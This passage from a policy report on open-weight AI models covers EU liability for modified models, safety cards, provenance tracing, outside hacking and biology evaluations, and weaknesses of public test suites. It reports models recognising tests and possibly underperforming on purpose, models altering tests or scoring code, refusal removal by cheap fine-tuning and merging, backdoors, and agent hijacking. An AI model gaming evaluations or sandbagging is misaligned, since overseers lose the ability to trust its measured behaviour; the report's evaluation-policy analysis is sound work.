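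## Who is responsible after a model is modified

A provider has no control over the versions of its model that other people later upload, even if it has tested the model in every state it can think of. Under EU law, the people who make those versions rarely have a duty to test them, because the European Commission normally treats someone who modifies a model as a provider only if they have done a very large amount of extra training.

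### One model and five parties

In the section on EU law, a company outside the EU trained the larger of two hypothetical models with 3×10^25 operations and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Suppose that this model has 400 billion parameters and was trained on 12.5 trillion tokens. A software firm fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of job applications and interview notes, and uploads the result. A hobbyist then merges the firm's version with a variant of the same model that somebody has trained to stop refusing requests. A recruitment company builds the merged model into a tool that screens job applicants.

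The merged model may refuse very little, and anyone can download it. The first provider tested a different set of weights.

| Party | What it does | Provider of a general-purpose model? |
|---|---|---|
| Original company | Trains and uploads the model | Yes, with systemic-risk duties |
| Software firm | Fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens | No |
| Hobbyist | Merges two versions | Probably not |
| Hugging Face | Hosts all the versions | No |
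| Recruitment company | Builds the merged model into a tool | No, but provider of the finished system |

The recruitment company does have duties of its own, starting in December 2027, because the Act treats software that screens job applicants as high-risk. A company that puts its own name on another provider's high-risk system or substantially modifies it takes on the provider's duties under Article 25, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25 Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain*. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported in June 2026 that the AI Office was still writing guidelines on how to apply these provisions. But these duties concern the screening tool, so they wouldn't lead anyone to check whether the merged weights could help with a cyberattack.

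Long chains like this are common for open-weight models and often cross borders. Casper and colleagues warn that such chains make it easier for one participant to introduce harmful behaviour, such as a backdoor, and harder to tell who is accountable for it.

### The one-third rule

Under the AI Act, modifying a general-purpose model can produce a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when the modifier becomes the provider. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, describes the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines as an attempt to fill this gap. The guidelines were still on the Commission's website in late August 2026, though the Commission can amend or withdraw them at any time.

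According to the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The European Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more computation. It expects few modifications to meet the threshold at present and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

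For the example model, the threshold is a third of 3×10^25, or 10^25 operations. A common estimate is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so this model needs about 2.4×10^12 operations per token. The table shows how far typical changes fall below that threshold.

| Change | Training tokens | Operations | Share of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals with a small set of harmful examples | 100,000 | 2.4×10^17 | 1 in 42 million |
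| The software firm's fine-tuning | 100 million | 2.4×10^20 | 1 in 42,000 |
| Hostile fine-tuning on as much text as in *Deep Ignorance* | 300 million | 7.2×10^20 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Enough training to reach the line | 4.2 trillion | 10^25 | All of it |

#### When nobody knows the original figure

Many providers don't disclose how much computation they used to train a model. A modifier then has to estimate the amount if possible. This is often feasible for an open-weight model because the number of parameters is public and the provider may have published the amount of training data. If the modifier can't make an estimate, the cutoff becomes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3×10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model and 3.3×10^22 for any other general-purpose model.

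The fallback is stricter for the example model, whose threshold drops from 10^25 to 3.3×10^24 operations. The difference is larger for the smaller model from the section on EU law, which took 5×10^24 operations to train. If that figure is public, a modifier can use up to about 1.7×10^24 operations, but if it isn't and the modifier can't estimate it, the limit is 50 times lower. A modifier can therefore take on duties because the original provider didn't publish the figure.

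#### Two awkward cases

The one-third rule can also leave no one responsible for evaluating a model that exceeds the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. Suppose a provider trains a model with 8×10^24 operations and another company adds 2.5×10^24. The total is 1.05×10^25, so the first provider would have had to evaluate the model for systemic risks if it had done all the training itself. But the second company added slightly less than a third of the original amount, so under the rule of thumb it isn't a provider.

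The guidelines don't settle how the one-third rule applies to merged models. Combining two sets of weights takes almost no computation, but the Commission wants providers to include the training of all the original weights when they calculate a merged model's total computation. If the one-third rule used the same method, merging in another model of the same size would exceed the threshold, whereas hardly any merger would if only the merging itself counted.

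### What the new provider must do

A modifier who crosses the threshold with an ordinary general-purpose model has fairly light duties. The technical documentation has to cover only the modification, and the copyright policy and training summary have to cover only the new data. A modifier based outside the EU also needs a representative there. The open-source exemption can remove some of these duties, as it can for an original provider.

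The modifier's duties are much heavier if the original was a systemic-risk model. The Commission presumes that the modified version also has high-impact capabilities, so the modifier must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55, including its testing requirements.

The European Commission's FAQ describes the duties for significant modifications as limited to documenting the changes and the new training data. This is confusing because the guidelines apply that limit to documentation and copyright, but not to the evaluation of systemic risks. A company that significantly modifies a systemic-risk model would be unwise to rely on the FAQ and skip the evaluations.

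### Why cheap changes fall through

The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor measure of how dangerous the modification is. The tests on Llama models showed that removing safeguards can take a few dozen examples or no training at all. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that regulatory thresholds based on computation or data can miss such changes, and that modifiers could stop just below a threshold.

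The Commission has some room to respond. In *General-purpose AI models*, the law firm CMS calls a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk the "core materiality test". The threshold of one-third of the original computation is only a rule of thumb for applying that test. Removing the refusals from a systemic-risk model could plausibly count as a significant change in systemic risk. But according to the FAQ, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they use more than a third of the original computation. A small firm that relied on this would have good reason to complain if the Commission treated it as a provider.

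The hobbyist might escape even then, because a free upload made for fun may not count as a commercial activity.

A stricter rule could reach companies and hobbyists who openly publish modified versions, which save attackers the work of making their own. It would also help honest firms discover when their fine-tuning has accidentally weakened a model's safeguards. It wouldn't stop serious criminals, who are unlikely to notify the Commission before they retrain a model.

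### Other ways to assign the duty

#### A trigger based on behaviour

A regulator could make modifiers responsible whenever the model's behaviour changes enough, however little computation the change takes. For instance, anyone who publishes a modified model might have to run the relevant parts of the suite if that model complies with dangerous requests much more often than the original. This rule would probably cover the hobbyist's merged model.

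The main difficulty is that a firm that modifies a model has to test it to find out whether the duty to run evaluations applies. A firm can also trigger the duty by accident, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. The initial check should be manageable, since it could consist of a few hundred requests and an automated grader. A firm whose model had become much less likely to refuse requests would also benefit from finding out before its customers did.

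A simpler version would classify modifications by type. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), Hacker and Holweg proposed in 2025 that minor fine-tuning, new standing instructions and access to outside documents should count as insubstantial. They would count heavier fine-tuning, training on human or AI feedback, and jailbreaking as substantial.

This would catch some changes that take too little compute to meet the one-third rule, but the type of modification doesn't reliably indicate its effect. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) points out that companies using high-risk systems could steer a model with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, then argue that they hadn't substantially modified it, even if the effect was the same. Treating every jailbreak as a substantial change would also go too far, because a user could become a provider just by writing a prompt. Applying the rule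 only to people who distribute the result would avoid this.

#### A duty on the first provider

The original provider could instead test the changes that others are likely to make to its model. One good tampering evaluation would serve everyone who builds on the model, and the provider usually has more money and expertise than they do.

For systemic-risk models, this fits the reasoning behind the current rule. The Commission holds modifiers responsible above the one-third line partly because the first provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect systemic risk. This suggests that the first provider can foresee the effects of many smaller changes. If it has tested the model with its refusals removed, it matters much less that the person who removes them has no duty. The gap remains for models below the systemic-risk threshold, because their providers have no duty to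 do this testing.

The strongest objection to making the original provider responsible for foreseeable changes is that the list of such changes is open-ended, and the provider would be answering for the actions of strangers. Someone may also invent a better attack a year after release. The duty would stay within reasonable limits if the provider tested against an attacker with a fixed budget, using the best methods known at release. But those tests wouldn't cover a company that spent months training the model on private hacking data. That company knows best what it has added, and should have to test the result even if it used far less than a third of the computation that went into training the original model.

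#### Retesting only what changed

A modifier usually won't need to repeat the whole suite. The earlier suite has 12 cells, covering four dimensions in three states. The software firm could normally reuse the four hostile fine-tuning results, because an attacker could just as easily start from the original weights. If it publishes only the weights, it can also skip the four tests with guardrails, leaving only the four without them. A company that trained the model on hacking data would also need to repeat the hostile fine-tuning test for cyberattacks, for a total of five.

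The objection is that nobody can reliably predict which results a change will affect. If the software firm chose its tests by subject, it might conclude that job applications are unrelated to weapons and run no tests, even though its fine-tuning could have weakened the model's refusals. The firm should therefore run a short screening test in all four dimensions and repeat the full test in any dimension where the result has changed by more than the margin of error.

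These approaches work best together. The first provider should test how the model behaves after cheap, predictable changes, and anyone who publishes a modified model in the course of business should run the screening test. Full tests would be necessary only if the screening result changed or the modifier deliberately added dangerous capabilities. The first provider could publish a screening test with the weights, so that small firms wouldn't have to design their own.

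### Sending safety information along with the weights

To retest only part of a suite, a modifier needs to know which model it started from and what the earlier tests found. Hugging Face has a place for this information in the model card, a page that describes a model and accompanies its files, but the cards often omit it.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the site in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card and 75% had safety-specific fields, but only 21% referred to an acceptable use policy. More popular models didn't have better safety documentation, so demand from users doesn't seem to be improving it.

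The study's keyword counts probably overstate how many cards address safety risks. It found keywords for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks on 256 cards, but its list for that category included any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that only mentioned a model's coding capabilities could count.

#### The safety card

Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card that would record:

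- **Ancestry:** the base model and version, any merging, and any other models that generated training data or feedback
- **Alignment history:** which kinds of safety training the developer used, whether the feedback came from people or AI, and who tried to break the model
- **Operational tests:** how the model responded to direct harmful requests, rewording, role-play, long conversations and jailbreaks, with the size and date of the test and who graded it
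- **Open-weight risks:** whether testers could remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, and how much effort it took

The card would also warn modifiers that its results apply only to that release. After any fine-tuning, they should at least spot-check the main safety scenarios, and after a significant change they should rerun the safety tests. They should then update or replace the card.

If the hobbyist had filled in a card honestly, it would have shown the recruitment company that one parent of the merged model no longer refused requests. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that developers may present their models selectively, and suggest outside audits and checks by hosting platforms.

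The card would need changes to report the results of a shared suite. Numerical benchmark scores are optional, so two complete cards might still not be comparable. Its example subjects include medical advice, self-harm and child safety, but there is no entry for how much the model could help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. A regulator could add the suite's version number and the result for each cell. The template also has a space for the most effective way to bypass the safeguards. This information would help attackers as well as other testers, so a provider should publish how much effort the bypass takes and share the details only with people it trusts.

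#### Licences and use policies

A licence sets the legal terms for using and redistributing a model, while a use policy lists things people shouldn't do with it, and the two can conflict. Alibaba publishes most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that grants broad rights to use, change and share them. It also has a use policy, but Chae and colleagues found that the Qwen model cards don't mention it.

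Someone who breaks that policy may not have broken the licence. American courts are generally sceptical of terms that a website links to without making sure users know about them. The licence may also be legally weak, because copyright depends on human authorship and it's unclear whether model weights qualify. Even if the terms are enforceable, the provider usually can't see who is violating them.

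Chae and colleagues suggest rewriting the Apache 2.0 licence for AI models. The use policy would become part of the licence, and the model card would replace the copyright notice that people normally have to keep when they redistribute software. This could help keep the safety information with a model as it is copied repeatedly.

The new licence might no longer count as open source, because the Open Source Initiative doesn't allow licences to restrict fields of use. The EU's exemption, however, permits proportionate safety restrictions. A licence could go further and require anyone who redistributes a modified model to repeat certain tests. Under the Commission's guidelines, an ordinary model might lose its exemption because of that requirement, but providers of systemic-risk models aren't exempt anyway.

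Orrick's analysis recommends that providers and licensees address responsibility for modifications in their contracts, which is practical when two firms negotiate. Such terms would work best against established companies. They would do little about an anonymous hobbyist who downloads the files, removes the licence and uploads them again.

#### Tracing where a model came from

If the card is missing or false, investigators can try to establish a model's ancestry from its weights or behaviour. Casper and colleagues describe several methods.

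A provider can add a watermark to its model, such as an unusual response to a particular input or a faint pattern in the weights. Fine-tuning, compression, merging and deleting some of the weights are the most common changes people make to models, and each can make existing watermarks undetectable. A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that a model was not derived from the provider's.

Investigators can also compare two models' weights statistically to see whether their developers trained them independently. Comparing one pair takes little compute, but mapping all the models on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Existing methods are mostly designed for models with one parent, and they don't work well on merged models or on models trained on another model's outputs rather than built from its weights. The task is also harder when someone deliberately hides a model's origins.

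A third method is to create a cryptographic record proving how a developer trained a model, for example that they did not use a particular set of dangerous data. This currently takes too much computation to be practical for large models, and Casper and colleagues expect it to be useful for safety only in niche cases.

For now, statistical comparison is the most promising way to answer narrow questions, such as whether a suspicious model descends from a particular release. It could help a provider enforce its licence against a company that denied using its model. But investigators would still have to test the suspicious model to find out what it learned in later training. Casper and colleagues found no mention of tracing methods in the developers' technical reports they examined.

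### What the first provider can still do

Publishing the weights doesn't end the original provider's duties under EU law. A company with a systemic-risk model has to keep assessing and mitigating the risks throughout the model's life. It can repeat its tampering tests when someone discovers a better attack, and download popular modified versions to see how they behave. It can also correct its safety card, publish a safer version, warn companies it knows are using the model, and ask platforms to remove dangerous copies.

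The provider can't recall or monitor downloaded copies, and it can't require everyone who modifies the model to report their changes. If it released the model under a perpetual, irrevocable licence, it also can't withdraw permission from users who have followed the terms.

Suppose that, six months after release, researchers discover how to make the original model much better at finding software flaws. The provider can measure the improvement and warn the makers of the affected software. It can also test its next model with the new method before publishing that model's weights.

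## What providers report and who checks it

Most of what outsiders know about a model's safety tests comes from the company that ran them, and companies that release open-weight models publish little about theirs. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can test the model, so the company's account is easier to check than a closed developer's. However, these checks usually come too late to affect the release.

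### What surveys have found

In May 2026, the nonprofit research organisation RAND published the survey most directly relevant to open-weight models, by Paskov and colleagues. They argue that existing evaluation practices, largely designed for closed models, fail to account for the distinct risks of open ones. They propose four approaches to "proportional evaluation". Only one of the 37 model families they reviewed fulfilled all four, and most fulfilled none.

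Developers had released these models before the paper came out, so the review shows how far ordinary practice is from what these researchers recommend. It does not show that the developers of the other 36 families broke a rule.

Casper and colleagues ran into gaps in the public record when they compared attempts to filter training data, which had worked better in some models than in gpt-oss. Model cards often omit how much data the developer filtered or how much computing it spent on doing so, which makes precise comparisons difficult. (Stephen Casper also co-wrote the RAND paper, so these aren't two fully independent views of the field.)

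*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is a broader survey that scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclose about everything from training data to users. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7. Changes in method may explain part of the fall, because the researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added companies. They also had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, and these scored considerably lower than companies that prepared their own reports.

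Publishing a model's weights evidently does not guarantee that a company will be open about other things. Among developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are far more influential, averaged 30.

Most companies reported a wide range of evaluations, but often with too little detail to repeat them, and only some let outsiders test a model before deployment. The companies were most secretive about training data and training computation. Withholding the amount of computation matters in the EU because both the systemic-risk threshold and the one-third rule for modifiers depend on it. The scores date from before California's disclosure law took effect and before the European Commission could enforce the AI Act, so reporting may have improved since.

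### A test not done and a test not published

When a provider reports nothing about a risk, it may not have tested for it, or it may have tested and not published the result. Z.AI published coding results for GLM-5.2 in June 2026 but, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), reported nothing on hacking, safeguards, or agent hijacking, which is prompt injection aimed at AI agents. In August, Z.AI published scores on two hacking benchmarks for the model's successor, GLM-5.3, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported. The company may have started running such tests over the summer, or it may already have been running them without publishing the results.

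If nobody ran a test, even the provider doesn't know the danger, and the regulator has to require the test. If the provider has an alarming result that it hasn't published, the regulator has to require disclosure and will want to know why it released the model anyway.

Surveys of published documents can't show whether a provider skipped an evaluation or ran it without publishing the results, so any coverage figure based on them is a minimum. A provider that publishes results for five of a suite's 12 cells might have tested only those five, for 42% coverage, or all 12.

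A regulator could fix this with little effort by requiring the provider to mark every cell: tested and published, tested with the result sent only to the regulator, or not tested, with a reason. Some results should go only to the regulator, such as the details of how testers made a model better at biology. The regulator could punish a provider for falsely marking a cell as tested, whereas a provider that leaves a cell blank makes no claim. The provider should also have to list every full run of a test, because otherwise it could run the test five times and publish only the best score.

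### Testing the weights without permission

Government institutes and nonprofits don't need the provider's consent to test public weights. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 on tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and compared it with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind them in capability and refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it.

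This is good evidence that the public can get different things from the two models, but weaker evidence that the models differ in what they can do, because a refusal doesn't show whether a model could have answered. CAISI avoided this problem in its own tests by using versions of the American closed models with the system-level safeguards switched off, which requires the developers' cooperation.

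CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July. It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran them on its own servers, and began by reproducing two of Z.AI's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

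CAISI's results on refusals were more mixed than SaferAI's. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for the same sort of help without stating a malicious purpose. SaferAI therefore probably found no refusals partly because of how it worded its tasks. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones.

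CAISI didn't test a version of the model with its refusals removed, although it had the weights and acknowledged that users could make such a version. Its tests would supply some of the results a shared suite requires for models without guardrails, but none for hostile fine-tuning. This omission probably makes little difference for exploit development, because the model never refused those tasks. For openly malicious hacking requests and for biology, the results could considerably understate what the model would do with its refusals removed.

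Government testers can also have a stake in the result. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) likens Chinese models to the Huawei network equipment that the United States later paid billions to remove, and warns that the models' behaviour and security can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect. This worry is reasonable because models can contain hidden backdoors, but no clean test result could dispel it. Still, CAISI's findings were not all unfavourable to Chinese models, since none of the public hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2.

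#### Earlier but thinner, or later and fuller

The latest US government test of a Chinese open-weight model appears to be the joint assessment of Kimi K3 that UK AISI and CAISI published on 23 July 2026. The weights were due four days later, so Moonshot could still have changed its plans. Testing the model this early limited what the assessment could cover. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of hacking evaluations, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone.

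Kimi K3 scored 32% on that test. It did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. These results are useful for judging hacking ability, but nobody could have based a decision about biology or loss of control on them.

UK AISI tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, after its weights were public. Moonshot had removed hacking-related data from the model's training, but in December UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted June model, on three new simulated networks. According to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the full attack on the smallest network in three of ten attempts, against two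 of ten for Mythos 5, and refused nothing. Each successful attack cost about $42.

Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, and the networks had no active defenders. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how well an unfiltered version would have done, so the filtering may have had some effect. But it didn't stop the model from coming close to the level of a system that Anthropic lets only selected organisations use.

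| Model | Weights public (2026) | Outside test published | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | CAISI, 8 July | 22 days after |
| Kimi K3 | Due 27 July | UK AISI and CAISI, 23 July | 4 days before |
| GLM-5.3 | Late August | Irregular, by 29 October | About two months after |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Due by 4 November | UK AISI, 8 December | About five weeks after the planned date |

In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the private security firm Irregular tested Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on three suites that range from short technical exercises to an open-ended search for flaws in real targets. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that Z.AI's later model, GLM-5.3, completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the firm's best result from an openly available model.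 GLM-5.3 also repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests.

Tests run after a model is published can't inform the decision to publish it, but they are still useful. Network defenders can use the results to learn what to prepare for, and the next provider can use them as a baseline for judging marginal risk. The results also expose company reports that rated their own models too favorably.

### Letting outsiders in before release

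Evaluators can affect the decision to release a model only if they get access to it before the public does. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) tries to define it. The paper separates access to the model, information about it and time to test it, and defines three levels of access.

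| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Information they receive | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the answers | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also see some internals, such as the probability of each word | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Inspect everything and fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release that depends on the results |

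AL1 can include a version of the model without refusals or filters, if the provider makes one. But only AL3 lets evaluators fine-tune the model themselves, so at lower levels outsiders can't check the hostile fine-tuning cells before release. AL3 should therefore be the normal level for a strong open-weight model.

A provider that plans to publish its model's weights in three weeks loses little commercially by lending them to an evaluator now, so the usual objection to AL3, that it exposes valuable secrets, is weaker for open-weight models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) lists the weights among the things a model's owner most wants to protect, since training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, but makes an exception for companies that intend to publish them.

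The security objection is stronger. If the evaluator's copy leaks, the weights become public whether or not the provider would have released them, and the damage is greatest when the tests would have shown that they shouldn't be released. Charnock and colleagues suggest ways to reduce this risk, including temporary accounts, logs of everything evaluators do, and an interface that lets them fine-tune a model without having a copy of its weights. For the most capable models, evaluators could work on the provider's premises.

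Time is often the scarcest resource for testing. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Z.AI allowed somewhat more time for GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.AI delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Selected security partners had access in the meantime. Two weeks is ten business days, half of what the EU Code suggests for most evaluations. That leaves little time for specialist fine-tuning, and less for the provider to fix what testers find.

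Early access also takes staff time, which a small provider may not have. Charnock and colleagues recommend having one staff member deal with the evaluators and using standard terms so that each evaluation doesn't start with a negotiation.

Open weights remove one common doubt about early access, whether the company released the same model that the evaluators tested. The evaluator can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that differs if the weights change. Once the model is public, anyone can compute the fingerprint of the released file and check that it matches.

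### The weaknesses of a public suite

A shared evaluation suite is easiest to use if every provider can read it, but that access also makes it easier for a provider to score well without making its model safe.

#### Training on the test

If a model's training data includes the public questions from a dangerous-capability test, the model may memorise the answers and look more dangerous than it is, so its provider has no reason to cheat in this way. However, under a rule that compares each release with the best open model, an inflated score for that model would let a more dangerous new model through. Providers do have a reason to cheat on refusal tests, because they can train a model to refuse exactly the requests in the suite.

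Suppose a provider trains its model on the 1,000 harmful requests in a public suite until it refuses 98% of them, but the model refuses only 70% of requests it wasn't trained on. An evaluator with 200 held-out requests, which the suite's maintainers have kept private, would measure a refusal rate of about 70%, with a margin of error of six percentage points. The gap between that rate and 98% would make the cheating obvious.

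Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Outsiders therefore have to look for signs of overlap in the results. Z.AI placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on a widely used public benchmark and on PortBench, a private one in which models rewrite programs in another programming language.

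| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 |
| Mythos Preview | 89.6 | 80.1 |

GLM-5.2 was six points behind GPT-5.5 on the public benchmark and 36 behind on the private one. CAISI also measured it as significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, which is older than either model in Z.AI's comparison. Anyone who had only the public scores would have thought the models were much closer than they are. This doesn't prove that Z.AI trained on the test, because the tasks are different and Opus 4.8 also did much worse on PortBench.

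Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that in July 2026 NIST launched a platform that grades models on data exclusive to it. The platform covers only selected areas, but a safety suite could work the same way.

Held-out questions also have drawbacks. Experts have to write and keep replacing them, and a provider that disputes its score can't check the questions. Maintainers may also keep the set small to save money. With 30 requests instead of 200, the margin of error in the example would grow from six points to 16. CAISI's private set of malicious hacking requests has 30, which is enough to tell a model that usually refuses from one that usually complies, but not to rank two fairly cautious ones.

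Replacing old tests with new public ones isn't enough. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which no longer separated the best models well. These included 54.5% of the benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% of those less than two years old.

#### Models that recognise or cheat a test

Other models besides DeepSeek V4 Pro can recognise when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Such a model can behave better than usual during a test, and it might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from showing almost no evaluation awareness to nearly matching American models within a few months.

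The trend may continue as models grow. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers looked inside 15 open models, from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, for a signal that separates test prompts from ordinary ones. The signal grew stronger with model size, along a fairly regular curve. The experiment shows that large models have the means to game a test, but a model can carry such a signal without acting on it.

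In *Evaluation Awareness*, Joe O'Brien recommends that developers keep models' written reasoning readable, that policymakers standardise access for outside evaluators, and that developers strengthen safeguards after deployment. The last does little for open-weight models, since users can remove the safeguards. The first two suit these models well, because anyone with the weights can read the model's full reasoning and search its internal workings for signs that it has recognised the test. This work is slow and requires specialists. A suite should require evaluators to report, alongside the score, how often they found such signs.

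Even when a model isn't trying to look safe, it may cheat on tests that let it run code or use the internet by finding a way to score well without doing the task. NIST described how METR had caught models altering the tests or the scoring code. In a hacking test, this would overstate the model's skill at the assigned attack, although breaking into the scoring system also takes some skill. Evaluators can keep the scoring code where the model can't access it and read the records of successful attempts, but this adds hours of work to every test.

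#### Questions too dangerous to publish

A realistic question about making a pathogen can help someone make one, and a good answer certainly can. CAISI keeps its biology questions private for every model it tests. Its benchmark measures only whether a model answers and in how much detail, not whether the answer is right. A model that confidently gave useless instructions would therefore look as dangerous as one whose instructions worked. Checking accuracy would require biologists with the right clearance, and would leave the evaluator with a set of correct answers to guard.

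Confidential testing normally requires one side to trust the other. If the evaluator sends its questions to the provider's servers, the provider can record them and train on them. If the provider hands over the weights, it has to trust the evaluator to protect them. Once the weights are public, the evaluator can keep its questions secret by running them on its own machines, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Before release, it can do this only if the provider lends it the weights.

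When test questions are secret, the public has to take the result largely on trust, so secrecy should go no further than necessary. An evaluator can publish the number of questions, the subjects they cover, the attempts allowed, the grading method and the score, and let a second cleared institute repeat the test. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House kept its whole review framework unpublished, which went well beyond protecting the questions.

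#### Keeping scores comparable

Even honest evaluators can get different scores from the same weights. CAISI used a prompt that Z.AI recommends for mathematics, and found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified also tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because instructions, supporting software and token limits differ. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July assessment and 24% in the joint report on Kimi K3 two weeks later. That difference could change the outcome under a release rule with a three-point margin.

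Ulurmak and Kurban recommend version-locked evaluation, with the number of attempts fixed in advance. For a suite, that would mean freezing the questions, the grader, the prompts, the software around the model and the token limit under one version number, and rerunning that version on each new model. They also cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16% of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Evaluators should therefore have to publish a margin of error with every score from a suite.

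Freezing the method also leaves its mistakes uncorrected and gives providers longer to train on whatever is public. A frozen set-up may also underrate newer models if the suite can't use better software for running them. When the method changes, maintainers would have to run the old and new versions side by side for a while, roughly doubling the computation during the overlap. For a long simulated attack with 100 million tokens per attempt and ten attempts per model, this would add up to a billion tokens for each model tested.

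## Enforcing a testing duty across borders and after release

A well-designed test achieves little if developers can ignore the duty to run it. Hedlin names GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 as examples of capable open-weight models, and all four come from Chinese companies. American and European regulators have limited power over those companies, and no regulator can retrieve model files that people have already downloaded. A testing rule therefore has to work partly through the other organisations that handle a model.

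### Where a rule could bite

| Who | What a government could require | How people could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Test before the upload and withhold a model that fails | Publish from another country |
| Hosting platform | Refuse or remove untested models | Use a foreign site or share the files directly |
| Cloud company | Stop offering or running listed models | Alter the model, rent machines abroad or buy them |
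| Government purchaser | Buy only products built on tested models | Do without government customers |
| Business that deploys the model | Use only tested models and keep records | Conceal which model a product uses |

#### Providers

A government has the most power over a provider with staff and money in its territory. The EU can fine a foreign provider but may struggle to collect from one with no assets there.

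The United States has threatened Chinese providers with trade restrictions, but not for failing to test their models. In July 2026 a White House official accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model, which Moonshot denied. The treasury secretary then said that sanctions and the Entity List, a trade blacklist, were "on the table". ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* explains that sanctions could restrict Americans' dealings with a company, while the Entity List mainly restricts exports to it. Neither would remove copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) adds that the alleged offences were fraudulent API access and chip smuggling, which are unrelated to publishing weights.

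The Chinese government could do much more, because it could require Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI to run tests before every upload, while they can still hold a model back. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that the government was apparently considering export restrictions on AI technology, including open weights. But in a speech that month, Xi Jinping had called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded that China hadn't yet decided how to balance the two.

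#### Hosting platforms and cloud companies

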